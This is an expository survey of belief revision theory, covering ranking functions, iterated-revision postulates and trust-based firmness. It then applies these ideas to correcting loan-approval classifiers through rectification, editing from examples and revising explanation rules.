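After the first revision, the system believes that the applicant has defaulted (firmness 2) and will not repay (firmness 1). If the bank then discovers that the record belongs to someone else, revising by ¬d with firmness 2 restores every original rank. This works only because the system originally held ¬d with firmness 2. Revising with firmness 5 instead would make it hold ¬d more strongly than before the mistake. A system that has to undo corrections exactly should therefore store the firmness of the original belief before revising it.

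In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2013) gives a longer example. Sophia believes that Wednesday will be sunny (firmness 1), that it will rain on Tuesday (5) and that weather forecasts are always reliable (7). On Monday she learns, with firmness 13, that the forecast predicts rain for both days, and she now disbelieves that Wednesday will be sunny. On Tuesday the sun shines. She stops believing that forecasts are always reliable, still believes that she heard the forecast correctly, and again believes, with firmness 1, that Wednesday will be sunny. Her belief set did not contain that last belief between the two revisions, but her ranks still held the information she needed to recover it.

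Huber also argues for revising this way. He measures how strongly a person disbelieves something by the number of minimally reliable reports needed to overturn the disbelief. He cites a proof that the person's beliefs remain consistent and closed under logical consequence, whatever evidence arrives, if and only if these numbers form a ranking function and change by Spohn's rule or one of two related rules. Consistency matters for the goal of having only true beliefs because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, though Huber acknowledges that consistency is not enough to reach that goal.

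In 1991 Shenoy proposed a related rule that fixes the size of the shift instead of the final firmness. A report of d with strength 2 moves the default worlds down by 2 relative to the others. That only cancels the system's disbelief in d, so the system suspends judgement. A report of strength 4, or two reports of strength 2, produces the same ranks as the first revision in the table. Under Spohn's rule, repeating the revision by d with firmness 2 changes nothing. Shenoy's rule therefore suits a system that collects independent reports. If the user has already decided how firmly the system should end up believing d, Spohn's rule is more suitable.

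### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

The AGM postulates constrain a single revision. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for a reasoner who learns A and then B. These apply to the reasoner's epistemic state, not just its belief set. Each postulate corresponds to a condition on how learning A may reorder the worlds.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words | Condition on worlds after learning A |
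|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If B implies A, then (K ∗ A) ∗ B = K ∗ B | If the later information implies the earlier, the earlier makes no difference. | Worlds where A is true keep their order. |
| DP2 | If B implies ¬A, then (K ∗ A) ∗ B = K ∗ B | If the later information contradicts the earlier, the earlier makes no difference. | Worlds where A is false keep their order. |
| DP3 | If A ∈ K ∗ B, then A ∈ (K ∗ A) ∗ B | If B alone would lead to belief in A, learning A first does not prevent this. | A world where A is true stays more plausible than any world where A is false that it was ahead of. |
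| DP4 | If ¬A ∉ K ∗ B, then ¬A ∉ (K ∗ A) ∗ B | If B alone would not lead to disbelief in A, learning A first does not cause it. | A world where A is true does not fall behind a world where A is false that it was level with or ahead of. |

Huber states that ranking theory satisfies all four postulates. For Spohn's rule, this holds as long as no revision leaves its input less firmly believed than before. Suppose the loan system, in its original state, holds ¬d with firmness 2 and then revises by ¬d with firmness 1. The two worlds where the applicant does not repay now tie at rank 1. If the system next learns that the applicant will not repay, it suspends judgement about an earlier default. Without the first revision, it would have continued to believe that there was none, so DP3 fails. Shenoy's rule always meets the condition, because it only moves the worlds where the input is true down relative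 to the others.

*Full-meet revision*, the extreme AGM method that discards all old beliefs in any conflict, fails more seriously. It treats all worlds outside the current belief set as equally plausible. Aravanis (2025) proves in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that it violates DP2. In the loan example, the system might be told that the applicant has defaulted but will repay, and then that there was no default. DP2 requires it to end up believing that the applicant will repay, as it would after the second report alone. Full-meet revision leaves it with no belief either way about repayment.

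### Natural and lexicographic revision

Many methods satisfy the four postulates. Chandler and Booth (2020), in *Revision by Conditionals*, report broad agreement that the postulates need strengthening, but none about how. The main candidates differ in how far they promote the worlds where the new information is true:

- *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible worlds where A is true to the front, and leaves the order of all other worlds unchanged.
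- *Lexicographic revision* puts every world where A is true ahead of every world where A is false, and keeps the order within each group.

Restrained revision lies between them. It does what natural revision does, and also breaks ties between the remaining worlds in favour of those where A is true. In the loan example it gives the same result as natural revision, since no two worlds tie.

The difference appears when the system learns of a default and then receives convincing evidence that the applicant will repay. This evidence is surprising because the default led the system to expect the opposite.

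| Method | Order of worlds after learning d, most plausible first | Beliefs after then learning r |
|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | (d, ¬r), (¬d, r), (¬d, ¬r), (d, r) | No default, will repay |
| Lexicographic revision | (d, ¬r), (d, r), (¬d, r), (¬d, ¬r) | Default, will repay |
| Spohn's rule, d with firmness 2 | (d, ¬r), (d, r), (¬d, r), (¬d, ¬r) | Default, will repay |
| Spohn's rule, d with firmness 1 | (d, ¬r), then (d, r) and (¬d, r) tied, then (¬d, ¬r) | Will repay, no opinion about a default |

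Natural revision makes the system give up the default, although nobody has denied it. That would be a mistake if the default came from a court record, but may be reasonable if it came from a rumour. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) gives two cases with the same structure. A hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman says he saw a red bird in a certain thicket. If there is no bird in the thicket, the hunter should stop believing that the bird is red. A zoologist who believes it after reading that red birds have moved into the area should not give up the belief for that reason. Natural revision suits the hunter's case, and lexicographic revision suits the zoologist's.

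Spohn's rule can assign different firmness to the court record and the rumour. But according to *Belief Revision*, a critique of the field, Darwiche and Pearl's own rule for ranks gives any newly accepted proposition the lowest possible firmness. Under that rule, the loan system would always end up in the last row of the table.

Revision methods can also be judged by how well they find the truth from a stream of observations. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets, whose work Aravanis reviews, showed that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision is *universal*, meaning roughly that it can eventually reach the truth whenever any method can. Natural revision, also called minimal revision, is not universal in general, but Baccini and colleagues more recently found that it is universal in some restricted settings, including certain finite ones. A designer who expects a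 long series of accurate observations thus has a reason to prefer lexicographic revision, though the result is less relevant to a system whose users are often wrong.

### Revising by a conditional

When the system learns only that there was a default, Spohn's rule never changes what it would conclude about repayment given a default. The conditional rank of r given d is 1 both before and after the system learns d. Huber calls this property rigidity and notes that it preserves independence, so revising by one of two mutually irrelevant propositions does not make them relevant to each other. But a user who wants to correct the conditional belief "if there was an earlier default, the applicant will not repay" needs another operation.

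Kern-Isberner's *c-revision* shifts worlds by the same amount within each of three groups: those that confirm the new conditional, those that refute it, and those to which it does not apply. Her paper *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* extends this to several conditionals at once, treating worlds alike if they confirm and refute the same new conditionals. She calls this the principle of *conditional preservation*. It needs no order of priority among the conditionals.

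To accept "if d then r", the loan system must give (d, r) a lower rank than (d, ¬r). The ranks are currently 3 and 2, so adding 1 to the rank of (d, ¬r) produces only a tie. Adding 2 is enough:

| Possible world | Effect of "if d then r" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier default, will repay | Does not apply | 0 | 0 |
| No earlier default, will not repay | Does not apply | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier default, will repay | Confirms | 3 | 3 |
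| Earlier default, will not repay | Refutes | 2 | 4 |

The system still believes that the actual applicant has never defaulted and will repay. However, although the user asked only for a new conditional, the revision also made the system slightly more confident in "no earlier default". The firmness of that belief rose from 2 to 3 because the lowest-ranked world with a default now has rank 3.

Subtracting 1 from the rank of (d, r) and adding 1 to the rank of (d, ¬r) would avoid this side effect. The ranks become 2 and 3, so the system accepts the conditional and still holds "no earlier default" with firmness 2. Each group still moves as a unit, so conditional preservation allows this revision. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) makes the general point that minimal change does not completely determine how to revise by a conditional.

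An example from Chandler and Booth supports raising the ranks of the worlds that refute the conditional. Two children, Akira and Bashir, slept in a bunk bed, and both beds were unmade in the morning. Their parent believes that they slept in separate beds, but has no opinion about who slept where. The parent then learns that if Akira slept on top, Bashir did too, because Bashir dislikes having people above him. The parent should conclude that Akira slept on the bottom and Bashir on top. The two arrangements with separate beds start at rank 0, and the two with a shared bed start at rank 1. Adding 2 to the rank of the arrangement that refutes the conditional gives the right conclusion. If the parent instead adds 1 to that rank and subtracts 1 from the rank of the arrangement that confirms the conditional, "both on top" drops to rank 0. The parent then no longer believes that the children slept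 in separate beds, although nothing suggests that they shared one.

A simpler proposal is to revise by the classical formula "¬d or r", which rules out only the world (d, ¬r). With natural revision this has no effect in the loan example, because the formula is already true in the most plausible world. Lexicographic revision moves (d, ¬r) to the end of the order, so the system accepts the conditional. Chandler and Booth prove that, under mild conditions, lexicographic revision is the only method for which the formula always suffices. For other methods, they propose that the system first revise by the formula, then change the resulting order as little as possible to make the conditional acceptable, without rearranging the worlds where the formula is true. They measure change by counting the pairs of worlds that two orderings compare differently, and prove that there is always exactly one closest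 ordering. In the loan example, this is the ordering that c-revision produces.

With ranks, the classical formula works if the system believes it firmly enough. Revising by "¬d or r" with firmness 2 changes nothing, because the system already believes it that firmly, but revising with firmness 4 gives the ranks in the last column of the table. Hunter points out that a concrete rule by Kern-Isberner for revising by conditionals subtracts one rank from another, so it is not well defined for the infinite ranks that Hunter uses for nearly counterfactual suppositions.

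### Where firmness comes from

Spohn's rule needs a number with every input, and belief revision theory does not supply it. Huber suggests that the number should reflect the reliability of the source. Sophia should believe that it is raining more firmly if she sees the rain than if a trusted friend tells her about it, and more firmly still than if she has only heard a forecast. This orders the sources but gives no way to calculate the numbers. Huber's definition in terms of independent, minimally reliable sources does not help much in practice, since he concedes that real sources are usually neither.

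Hunter and Tadey (2022), in *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision*, calculate the numbers from a source's past reports. Their *trust graph* assigns a weight to every pair of possible worlds, which expresses how far the source can be trusted to tell the two apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every pair of worlds the same starting weight, equal to the number of past reports.
2. For each past report that proved correct, add 1 to the weight of every pair in which the report is true in one world and false in the other. For each report that proved wrong, subtract 1 from the same weights.
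3. Turn the weights into distances. The distance between two worlds is the smallest number m such that a path connects them on which no step has a weight above m.
4. When a new report arrives, add to each world's rank its distance from the nearest world where the report is true. Then subtract a constant from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0.

Suppose a credit agency has made four reports about earlier defaults, three of them correct. The weight between any world with a default and any world without one is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. If the agency now reports a default, the worlds without one gain 6 ranks, and the loan system believes the report with firmness 4. If only one of the agency's four earlier reports had been correct, the weight would be 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The new report would then only cancel the system's disbelief in a default, and the system would suspend judgement. In this simple case the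 method amounts to Shenoy's rule with a learned strength.

The example also shows a weakness. A false report raises the starting weight by 1 in step 1 and lowers the weight by 1 in step 2. If all of an agency's reports concern the same question, its false reports cancel out, and its final weight is twice the number of correct ones. An agency with 10 correct reports and 90 false ones would have a weight of 20, while one with 3 correct reports and no false ones would have 6. Fixing the starting weight in advance solves this problem because false reports then reduce trust. But whoever chooses the starting weight also influences how firmly the system believes every later report.

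Hunter and Tadey's software, T-BEL, works this way, and *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* describes it more fully. Users enter a starting weight, past reports and initial beliefs, and the program calculates the revised beliefs. It can combine trust and belief by adding ranks, as above, or use trust only to decide which part of a report to accept. For example, if a radio announcer who is good at telling whether it is sunny, but not whether it is humid, reports sunny and humid weather, the listener revises only by "it is sunny". This second method avoids comparing degrees of trust with degrees of belief, which may be on different scales. A bank could use it for reports from an agency that knows about past defaults but has no special insight into future repayment.

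Adding the ranks can also lead to a compromise. In the 2022 paper, a man outside a building believes the light is on in room A and off in room B. An unreliable colleague inside reports the reverse. The man's disbelief in the reported arrangement has rank 1, and so does his trust in the colleague's ability to tell the two arrangements apart. He ends up believing only that exactly one light is on.

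Hunter and Tadey checked the program on small examples against trust graphs they had worked out by hand. They did not test whether learned firmness leads to more accurate beliefs than a fixed value would. The program becomes too slow to be practical at ten propositions, which produce 1,024 worlds and over half a million pairs.

### Which states a system can reach

Postulates restrict individual revisions but do not show whether a series of revisions could bring a system to a particular state, such as one in which two outcomes are equally plausible. Liberatore investigated this for ten methods that revise orderings of worlds rather than numerical ranks. The table shows four of the abilities he considered.

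| Methods | Reach any ordering from total ignorance | Reverse an ordering completely | Make any two worlds equally plausible | Return to total ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full-meet, plain severe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Radical | No | No | Yes | Yes |

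Very radical revision keeps the order of the worlds where the new information is true and makes all the others equally implausible. The severe methods merge some levels of the old ordering. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can split levels but never merge them, so two worlds that differ in plausibility can swap places but never become equally plausible. If the loan system used lexicographic revision and ranked employed applicants as better risks than self-employed ones, no further information could make it rank them equally.

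A reasoner is in total ignorance when all worlds are equally plausible. Liberatore proves that a revision method can't return a reasoner to this state if it satisfies Success and if learning a tautology, a sentence true in every world, changes nothing. Suppose revising by A leads to total ignorance. Every world is then among the most plausible. Success requires A to be true in all the most plausible worlds, so A is a tautology. But learning a tautology changes nothing, so the reasoner was already in total ignorance. Radical revision can return a reasoner to total ignorance, so it must violate one of the two conditions.

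A system that must be able to forget everything about an applicant therefore needs another operation, such as contraction. Spohn's rule can also do this if it allows a firmness of 0, but the system then suspends judgement on the input, which violates Success. Starting from the original loan ranks, revising by d with firmness 0 gives rank 0 to (¬d, r) and (d, ¬r), and rank 1 to the other two worlds. Revising next by "exactly one of d and r is true", again with firmness 0, gives all four worlds rank 0.

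Liberatore does not recommend one method for every purpose. Someone starting to read about an unfamiliar subject may need a method that can reach any ordering from ignorance, but in some applications, certain orderings make no sense. He also points out that methods can make up for each other's limitations. For example, lexicographic and full-meet revision together can reach every ordering except total ignorance, although neither can do so alone.

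### A reinforcement learner with ranked beliefs

In *Improved Revision of Ranking Functions for the Generalization of Belief*, a 2011 conference paper, Häming and Peters added a ranking function to a learning agent and tested the result. The agent used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates, by trial and error, how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The program extracted conditionals of the form "in situation S, take action A" from its table of estimates and used them to revise the ranking function. The ranking function then restricted which actions the agent could choose.

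The existing method of revising by such conditionals changed the ranks just enough to make the most plausible world with S and A more plausible than the most plausible world with S but without A. Suppose an agent can go left, right or straight on, and learns first that it should not go left in some situation, then that it should not go straight on. With this method, it could end up believing that it should go left, even though right is the only remaining option. Häming and Peters's new method makes every world with S and A more plausible than every world with S but without A. This is lexicographic revision restricted to the worlds where S is true.

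The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal and 0.5 for getting closer, and lost 10 for falling and 1 for any other step. It perceived the goal's direction and rough distance, and any nearby obstacles. In some runs it also perceived irrelevant features of its surroundings, which tested whether it could learn to ignore them. Häming and Peters compared plain Q-learning with both revision methods over 300 episodes, averaging the results over 1,000 runs for the agents with ranks and 2,000 for plain Q-learning.

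The new method clearly outperformed the old one, which did worse than plain Q-learning without ranks and seemed to deteriorate over time. Häming and Peters suspect that harmful conditionals accumulated in the ranking function, but they did not investigate this. They compare the new method with plain Q-learning only in a graph, and report no margin or statistical test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of revision method affects what an agent learns, but weaker evidence that a learner benefits from having ranks.

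### Training as a series of revisions

Aravanis applies belief revision to the training of neural networks. The networks he considers take inputs that are all 0 or 1 and use a threshold to turn their output into 0 or 1. Each possible combination of inputs is a possible world, and the network's belief set corresponds to the combinations for which it outputs 1. Every adjustment of the weights during training may change which combinations these are, and so replace one belief set with another.

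This is an unusual sense of "belief", because the belief set describes in logical terms whom a bank's network approves, not what the network takes to be true about them. A network that approved every applicant would count as having no beliefs beyond tautologies, and one that approved nobody would count as believing a contradiction.

Aravanis had earlier proved that one full-meet revision followed by one full-meet contraction can represent any single adjustment. The new paper replaces these with lexicographic revision and *moderate contraction*, which satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and their counterparts for contraction. Like any AGM contraction by A, moderate contraction adds the most plausible worlds where A is false to the worlds considered open. It then ranks the other worlds where A is false ahead of the remaining worlds where A is true. If the loan system gave up "no earlier default"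 in this way, it would consider (¬d, r) and (d, ¬r) open, rank (d, r) next, and rank (¬d, ¬r) last.

The new theorem depends on a condition that Aravanis calls (SD). Under (SD), as training approaches any later stage, the set of inputs for which the network's current output differs from its output at that stage may only shrink. If the outputs are 0 and 1, this means that the network's output for any given input changes at most once during training. If the condition holds, a single revision operation and a single contraction operation can represent the whole series of adjustments.

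Aravanis says that the condition is not guaranteed but often holds in practice, and gives two examples. In one, a network learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 62.5%, 75% and finally 100%, and it satisfied the condition at every stage. But the network began by accepting all eight possible inputs, and training only shrank the set it accepted. Each belief set therefore only added to the one before, so no step required contraction or resolving a conflict.

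The other network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels each. Its accuracy rose over five stages from 43% to 97%, or 29 of the 30 images. Aravanis reports that its belief sets also satisfied the condition. But 100 pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, far too many to check, and the outputs for 30 of them cannot show that the condition holds for the rest. Two small networks are also little evidence of how often a larger network's output for the same input changes more than once.

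Even where the condition holds, the theorem describes training only after the fact. Each adjustment requires two sentences, one to revise by and one to contract by. Aravanis constructs both from the network's outputs before and after the adjustment, so writing them down requires already knowing the result. If the network accepts some of the same inputs before and after, the revision removes those it no longer accepts, and the contraction adds those it newly accepts. The earlier full-meet theorem is even less informative, because the same construction links any two consistent belief sets, including those of two unrelated networks.

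Aravanis interprets the two sentences as stand-ins for the training signal, because the labels on the training examples drive the adjustments. He leaves the exact relation between the sentences and the training data to future work. A predictive version would have to derive the sentences from the labels and the current weights before the adjustment, then correctly forecast how the network classifies inputs outside the training data.

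## Correcting a classifier through its rules

A bank employee who disagrees with a classifier's decision can often state a rule it should have followed, such as "customers with a low income but no debts can have a loan". Developers can translate some classifiers into Boolean circuits that give the same output for every input, and then change the circuit to fit the rule. For other classifiers, they can only revise a list of rules that roughly describes their behaviour.

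### Why ordinary revision does not fit a classifier

Suppose a circuit approves applicants exactly when they have no past default, and an expert adds that the bank should approve anyone with a steady income. The two statements are compatible, because both hold if nobody has both a steady income and a past default. The vacuity postulate therefore requires a reasoner to accept the expert's rule and give up nothing. But the combined beliefs then imply that no applicant has both a steady income and a past default, so they provide no decision for such applicants, the only ones the expert's rule affected.

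Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, use a similar example to argue that classifiers need an operation of their own. Beliefs about one actual situation may rule out any number of possibilities, but a classifier has to give exactly one output for every possible input. Their operation, *rectification*, gives background knowledge priority over the circuit, because the circuit comes from training data that may contain errors. A rectification operation must meet six conditions:

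| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| RE1 | The result is still a classifier, with exactly one output for every input. |
| RE2 | If the old output for an input already agrees with what the knowledge requires, it stays. |
| RE3 | The new output for every input agrees with what the knowledge requires. |
| RE4 | If the knowledge as a whole is contradictory, nothing changes. |
| RE5 | Rewording the circuit or the knowledge makes no difference. |
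| RE6 | Only the parts of the circuit and the knowledge that concern features and outputs matter. |

The knowledge requires an output if that output follows from the knowledge together with the input's features. If the knowledge is contradictory for an input, it counts as requiring no output for that input.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that every rectification operation satisfies the counterparts of Consistency and Extensionality, but none satisfies those of Success, Vacuity or the two supplementary AGM postulates. Success fails because background knowledge can contain claims that no classifier could satisfy. For example, if an expert adds that every defaulter has debts, the circuit must still give an output for a defaulter without debts. Rectification also violates some of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update, so it is neither revision nor update in the standard sense.

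### Rectifying a loan decision

Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, use the example of a bank employee, Alice, and a customer, Bob. The bank's predictor approves customers with a high income who have not repaid an earlier loan, and customers with a low income who have debts. Alice's own rules are that customers with a low income and no debts can have a loan, and that customers who have not repaid an earlier loan cannot. Bob has a low income, has repaid an earlier loan and has no debts.

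| Income | Repaid an earlier loan | Debts | Predictor | Alice's rules | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| High | No | Yes | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| High | Yes | No | Reject | No requirement | Reject |
| High | Yes | Yes | Reject | No requirement | Reject |
| Low | No | No | Reject | Contradictory | Reject |
| Low | No | Yes | Approve | Reject | Reject |
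| Low (Bob) | Yes | No | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Approve | No requirement | Approve |

The rectified circuit approves exactly the customers who have a low income and have repaid an earlier loan. Bob gets his loan, but customers with a high income and the same repayment record are still refused, which is presumably a mistake. Neither of Alice's rules covers them, so RE2 requires the predictor's decision to stay the same. Rectification corrects the errors that an expert's rules cover, but no others.

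For classifiers with a single yes-or-no output, Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that exactly one operation meets all six conditions. For any input, the knowledge requires approval, requires rejection or requires neither. RE3 settles the output in the first two cases, and RE2 keeps the old output in the third. The new circuit is therefore:

new = (old ∧ ¬N) ∨ P

Here P is true for the inputs that the bank must approve according to the knowledge, and N is true for those it must reject. To construct P, a program substitutes "true" and then "false" for the output in the knowledge, and keeps the inputs that are compatible only with "true". To construct N, it keeps those compatible only with "false". Each substitution takes a single pass, so the time to build the new circuit grows linearly with the combined size of the old circuit and the knowledge.

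When a classifier has several outputs, more than one operation meets the conditions. If a classifier labels applicants both "approve" and "low risk", and an expert's rule changes the first label, the second can change or stay the same under the conditions. One operation in the 2021 paper changes as few labels as possible. The computation is also much harder than with a single output. The paper's circuits grow exponentially with the number of features, and even finding the rectified output for one input is NP-hard in general. For some operations, finding that output is fast if developers first translate the knowledge into a form that allows quick consistency checks.

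Before changing a classifier, developers may want to know the share of possible inputs on which it already complies with the expert's knowledge. Coste-Marquis and Marquis suggest that a low share may be a reason to clean the training data and retrain. Computing this share exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, but it is again tractable for some restricted kinds of circuit.

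### Trees, software and an experiment

Rectification is most practical for models built from decision trees. Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that a program can rectify a single tree in polynomial time if the knowledge is also written as a tree. The program rectifies a random forest by rectifying each tree separately. All the trees then agree on the inputs for which the knowledge requires an output, and vote as before on the rest. Coste-Marquis and Marquis also describe a conversion for boosted trees, in which each tree adds to a running score.

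Decision trees often test the same number against several thresholds. *Rectification for Decision Trees*, from the CRIL computer science laboratory in Lens, France, uses an example that tests both whether a customer's annual income exceeds $20,000 and whether it exceeds $30,000. Any income above $30,000 is also above $20,000, so some combinations of answers never occur. Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that rectification works the same way when tests are linked like this.

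The usual alternative is to add the corrected case to the training data and retrain the model. The new model may still get that case wrong, even if it is as simple as a decision tree, and it may change its decisions on other cases. Rectification prevents both problems, but if Alice's rules contained an error, it would add that error to the classifier as reliably as it adds a correction. Coste-Marquis and Marquis leave faulty or conflicting expertise to future work.

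In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a software library that explains and corrects tree-based models. According to CRIL's *Rectification for Boosted Trees*, part of the library's documentation, the library can rectify only decision trees and random forests that choose between two classes. The algorithms for boosted trees and for more than two classes are still under development.

Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, extracted rules from data automatically and tested whether they could make decision trees and random forests more accurate and explain their decisions in more general terms. They report that both kinds of model can benefit. Because the rules came from data, the experiments do not show how much corrections from someone like Alice would help.

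### Editing from examples

People may find it easier to point to cases than to state rules. Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, study how a classifier should change when an expert supplies *positive examples*, which it should approve, or *negative examples*, which it should reject. In their version of the story, the predictor approves customers who have a high income, own their home and have no debts. Alice is certain that it should also approve two other profiles:

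- Bob has a low income, does not own his home, has no debts and has repaid an earlier loan.
- Cindy has a low income, owns her home, has debts and has repaid an earlier loan.

Rectification would add these two profiles to the approved ones and change nothing else. Schwind and colleagues also want to allow generalisation, so that customers who resemble Bob and Cindy can benefit. An operation for positive examples must meet four conditions:

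1. The edited classifier approves all the new examples.
2. If the old classifier already did so, nothing changes.
3. Rewording the classifier or the examples makes no difference.
4. If the edited classifier approves some further cases, including them among the examples would have given the same result.

The first condition corresponds to Success, and the second and fourth require minimal change. Consistency has no counterpart, because a classifier that rejects everyone is still a classifier. The paper defines five kinds of operation that meet the conditions. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 profiles, and the original predictor approves two of them.

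| Operation | Method | Customers approved after the edit | Profiles approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Add the examples and nothing else | The original two profiles, Bob's and Cindy's | 4 |
| Drastic | Forget the old classifier and keep the examples | Bob's and Cindy's profiles | 2 |
| Trivial | Approve everyone | Everyone | 16 |
| Dilation | Widen the approved set step by step until it includes the examples | Anyone with a high income, a home of their own or no debts | 14 |
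| Min-generalisation | Approve everyone who shares what each example has in common with the closest approved profiles | Anyone who has repaid an earlier loan and either owns a home or has no debts | 6 |

Dilation measures distance by counting the features on which two profiles differ. Bob and Cindy are each two features away from the nearest approved profile, so dilation approves every profile within two features of an already approved one. Min-generalisation is more selective, but it also withdraws approval from a homeowner with a high income and no debts who has never repaid a loan.

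Like the AGM postulates, the four conditions are weak. A predictor that responds to two examples by approving everyone can still satisfy them, and they do not determine which generalisation suits a bank.

To exclude negative examples, an operation swaps "approve" and "reject", carries out a positive edit and swaps back. Such an edit can undo an earlier positive one. For example, a fourth customer, Emir, owns his home but has a low income, debts and no record of repayment, and Alice is certain that the bank should reject him. If dilation first adds Bob and Cindy, the predictor approves anyone with at least one of three advantages: a high income, a home or no debts. Dilation with the labels swapped then narrows the approved set until it excludes Emir, which leaves only customers with at least two of these advantages. Bob and Cindy have one each, so they are excluded again.

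Schwind and colleagues prove that a different combination is safe. The program first makes any acceptable positive edit, then removes exactly the negative examples. After dilation, this would reject Emir's profile and keep the other 13.

The paper sets out conditions rather than algorithms and includes no experiments. It also assumes that every example is correct. Many learning methods deliberately avoid this assumption and may continue to misclassify an example that looks like noise. Schwind and colleagues suggest relaxing the first condition so that an example takes effect only once the learner has seen it often enough.

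### An approximate description of the model

Rectification and editing both need an exact logical description of the classifier and a trustworthy correction. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, by Antonio Rago and Maria Vanina Martinez, drops both requirements. It represents a model as an *explanation knowledge base* of two kinds of rule. A *data rule* specifies all the features of one case and the class the model gave it. An *explanation rule* is more general and comes from an explanation method that may be imprecise.

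Suppose a bank's model considers whether applicants have a steady income, a past default and savings. The bank has records of the model's decisions on four kinds of applicant, all with a steady income. The model approved those without a past default and rejected those with one, whether or not they had savings. The knowledge base therefore contains four data rules. An explanation method has added one explanation rule, "reject applicants with a past default".

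Rago and Martinez define three relations for such rules:

- One set of rules *enforces* another if, for every case that a rule in the second set covers, some rule in the first set covers it too and allows no class that the other rule excludes. "Reject applicants with a past default" enforces "reject applicants with a past default and no savings".
- A set of rules is *consistent* if any two rules that cover the same case have at least one class in common.
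- A rule is *τ-coherent* with the model if, among the recorded cases that it covers, the model's class agrees with the rule in at least a share τ of them. With τ = 1, the rule is simply *coherent*. A rule that covers no recorded case also counts as coherent.

They prove that a set of rules is coherent with the model exactly when it is consistent with the data rules, provided the data rules record the model's class for every known case. If a rule misdescribes the model's decision on a recorded case, it conflicts with the data rule for that case, which gives the actual decision. The bank can therefore test an explanation against its records without running the model.

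The proof also assumes that the rules being tested do not conflict with each other. The theorem does not state this assumption, but it is necessary. For example, one rule might approve all applicants without a steady income and another might reject them all. Each would count as coherent, because the bank has no records of such applicants, but together they are inconsistent.

### How far to trust the user

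Users give feedback in the form of a single rule. How it should affect the knowledge base depends on who they are, and Rago and Martinez distinguish three settings:

| | Development | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | A single user, such as a developer fixing errors | A small group, such as domain experts | A large number of users |
| Trust in feedback | Credulous: feedback has priority | Balanced: neither side has automatic priority | Sceptical: existing rules have priority |
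| Success | Full version | Weaker versions | Weaker versions |
| Inclusion | New version needed | New version needed | Weaker version |

The weaker versions of Success let the system reject some or all of a user's rule. Under *relative success*, the system either accepts the whole rule or leaves the knowledge base unchanged. *Weak success* requires the system to accept any rule that doesn't conflict with the knowledge base. *Proxy success* requires it to accept some part of the rule and to revise as if the user had stated only that part. Rago and Martinez consider relative success suitable for evaluation, and the other two suitable for both evaluation and deployment.

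Inclusion would allow only the user's rule to be added to the knowledge base, so the system could not replace an old rule with a narrower one. The paper therefore proposes versions of Inclusion that permit narrowing. Only the existing rules may be narrowed in development, only the user's rule in deployment, and both in evaluation.

Three other conditions suit every setting. A consistent knowledge base should stay consistent, though the authors would sometimes require this only of the data rules. Under *Relevance*, the system may remove a rule only if the rule contributes to a conflict. Under *Uniformity*, two pieces of feedback that conflict with exactly the same sets of existing rules should leave the same existing rules in place.

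### One rule in three settings

Suppose a user of the loan model gives the feedback "approve applicants with savings". This contradicts one data rule, which records that the model rejected applicants with a steady income, a past default and savings. It also contradicts the explanation rule, which rejects everyone with a past default. The principles in the paper support the following outcomes, if the bank decides to protect its data rules during evaluation:

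| Setting | User's rule | Conflicting data rule | Explanation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Approve applicants with savings (unchanged) | Removed | Reject applicants with a past default and no savings |
| Evaluation | Approve applicants with savings, unless they have both a steady income and a past default | Unchanged | Reject applicants with a past default, unless they have savings and no steady income |
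| Deployment | Approve applicants with savings and no past default | Unchanged | Reject applicants with a past default (unchanged) |

In development, the user's rule replaces the data rule, and the explanation rule becomes narrower to accommodate it. In deployment, the feedback only adds a decision where the knowledge base previously gave none. It now approves applicants with savings, no past default and no steady income.

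The evaluation outcome keeps as much of the feedback as the data rules allow, but the result is perverse. Among applicants with savings and a past default, the description now approves those without a steady income and rejects those with one. The bank's records cover only applicants with a steady income, so the feedback takes effect only for those without one. Under relative success, the bank could avoid this problem by rejecting the whole rule, but it would also lose the uncontroversial part.

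Rago and Martinez warn that any version of Success that lets a system accept only part of a rule could introduce bias, for example if the accepted part covers only an ethnic minority instead of the whole population. A user may intend a rule to apply to everyone, while existing records block it for some groups. To notice this, a bank would have to compare the rule the user gave with the one the system stored, and check which applicants the difference affects.

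### Drift between description and model

All these revisions change the knowledge base but not the model. After the revision in development, the description approves applicants with a steady income, a past default and savings, but the model still rejects them. Such an applicant could therefore read the explanation "we approve applicants with savings" and then be rejected.

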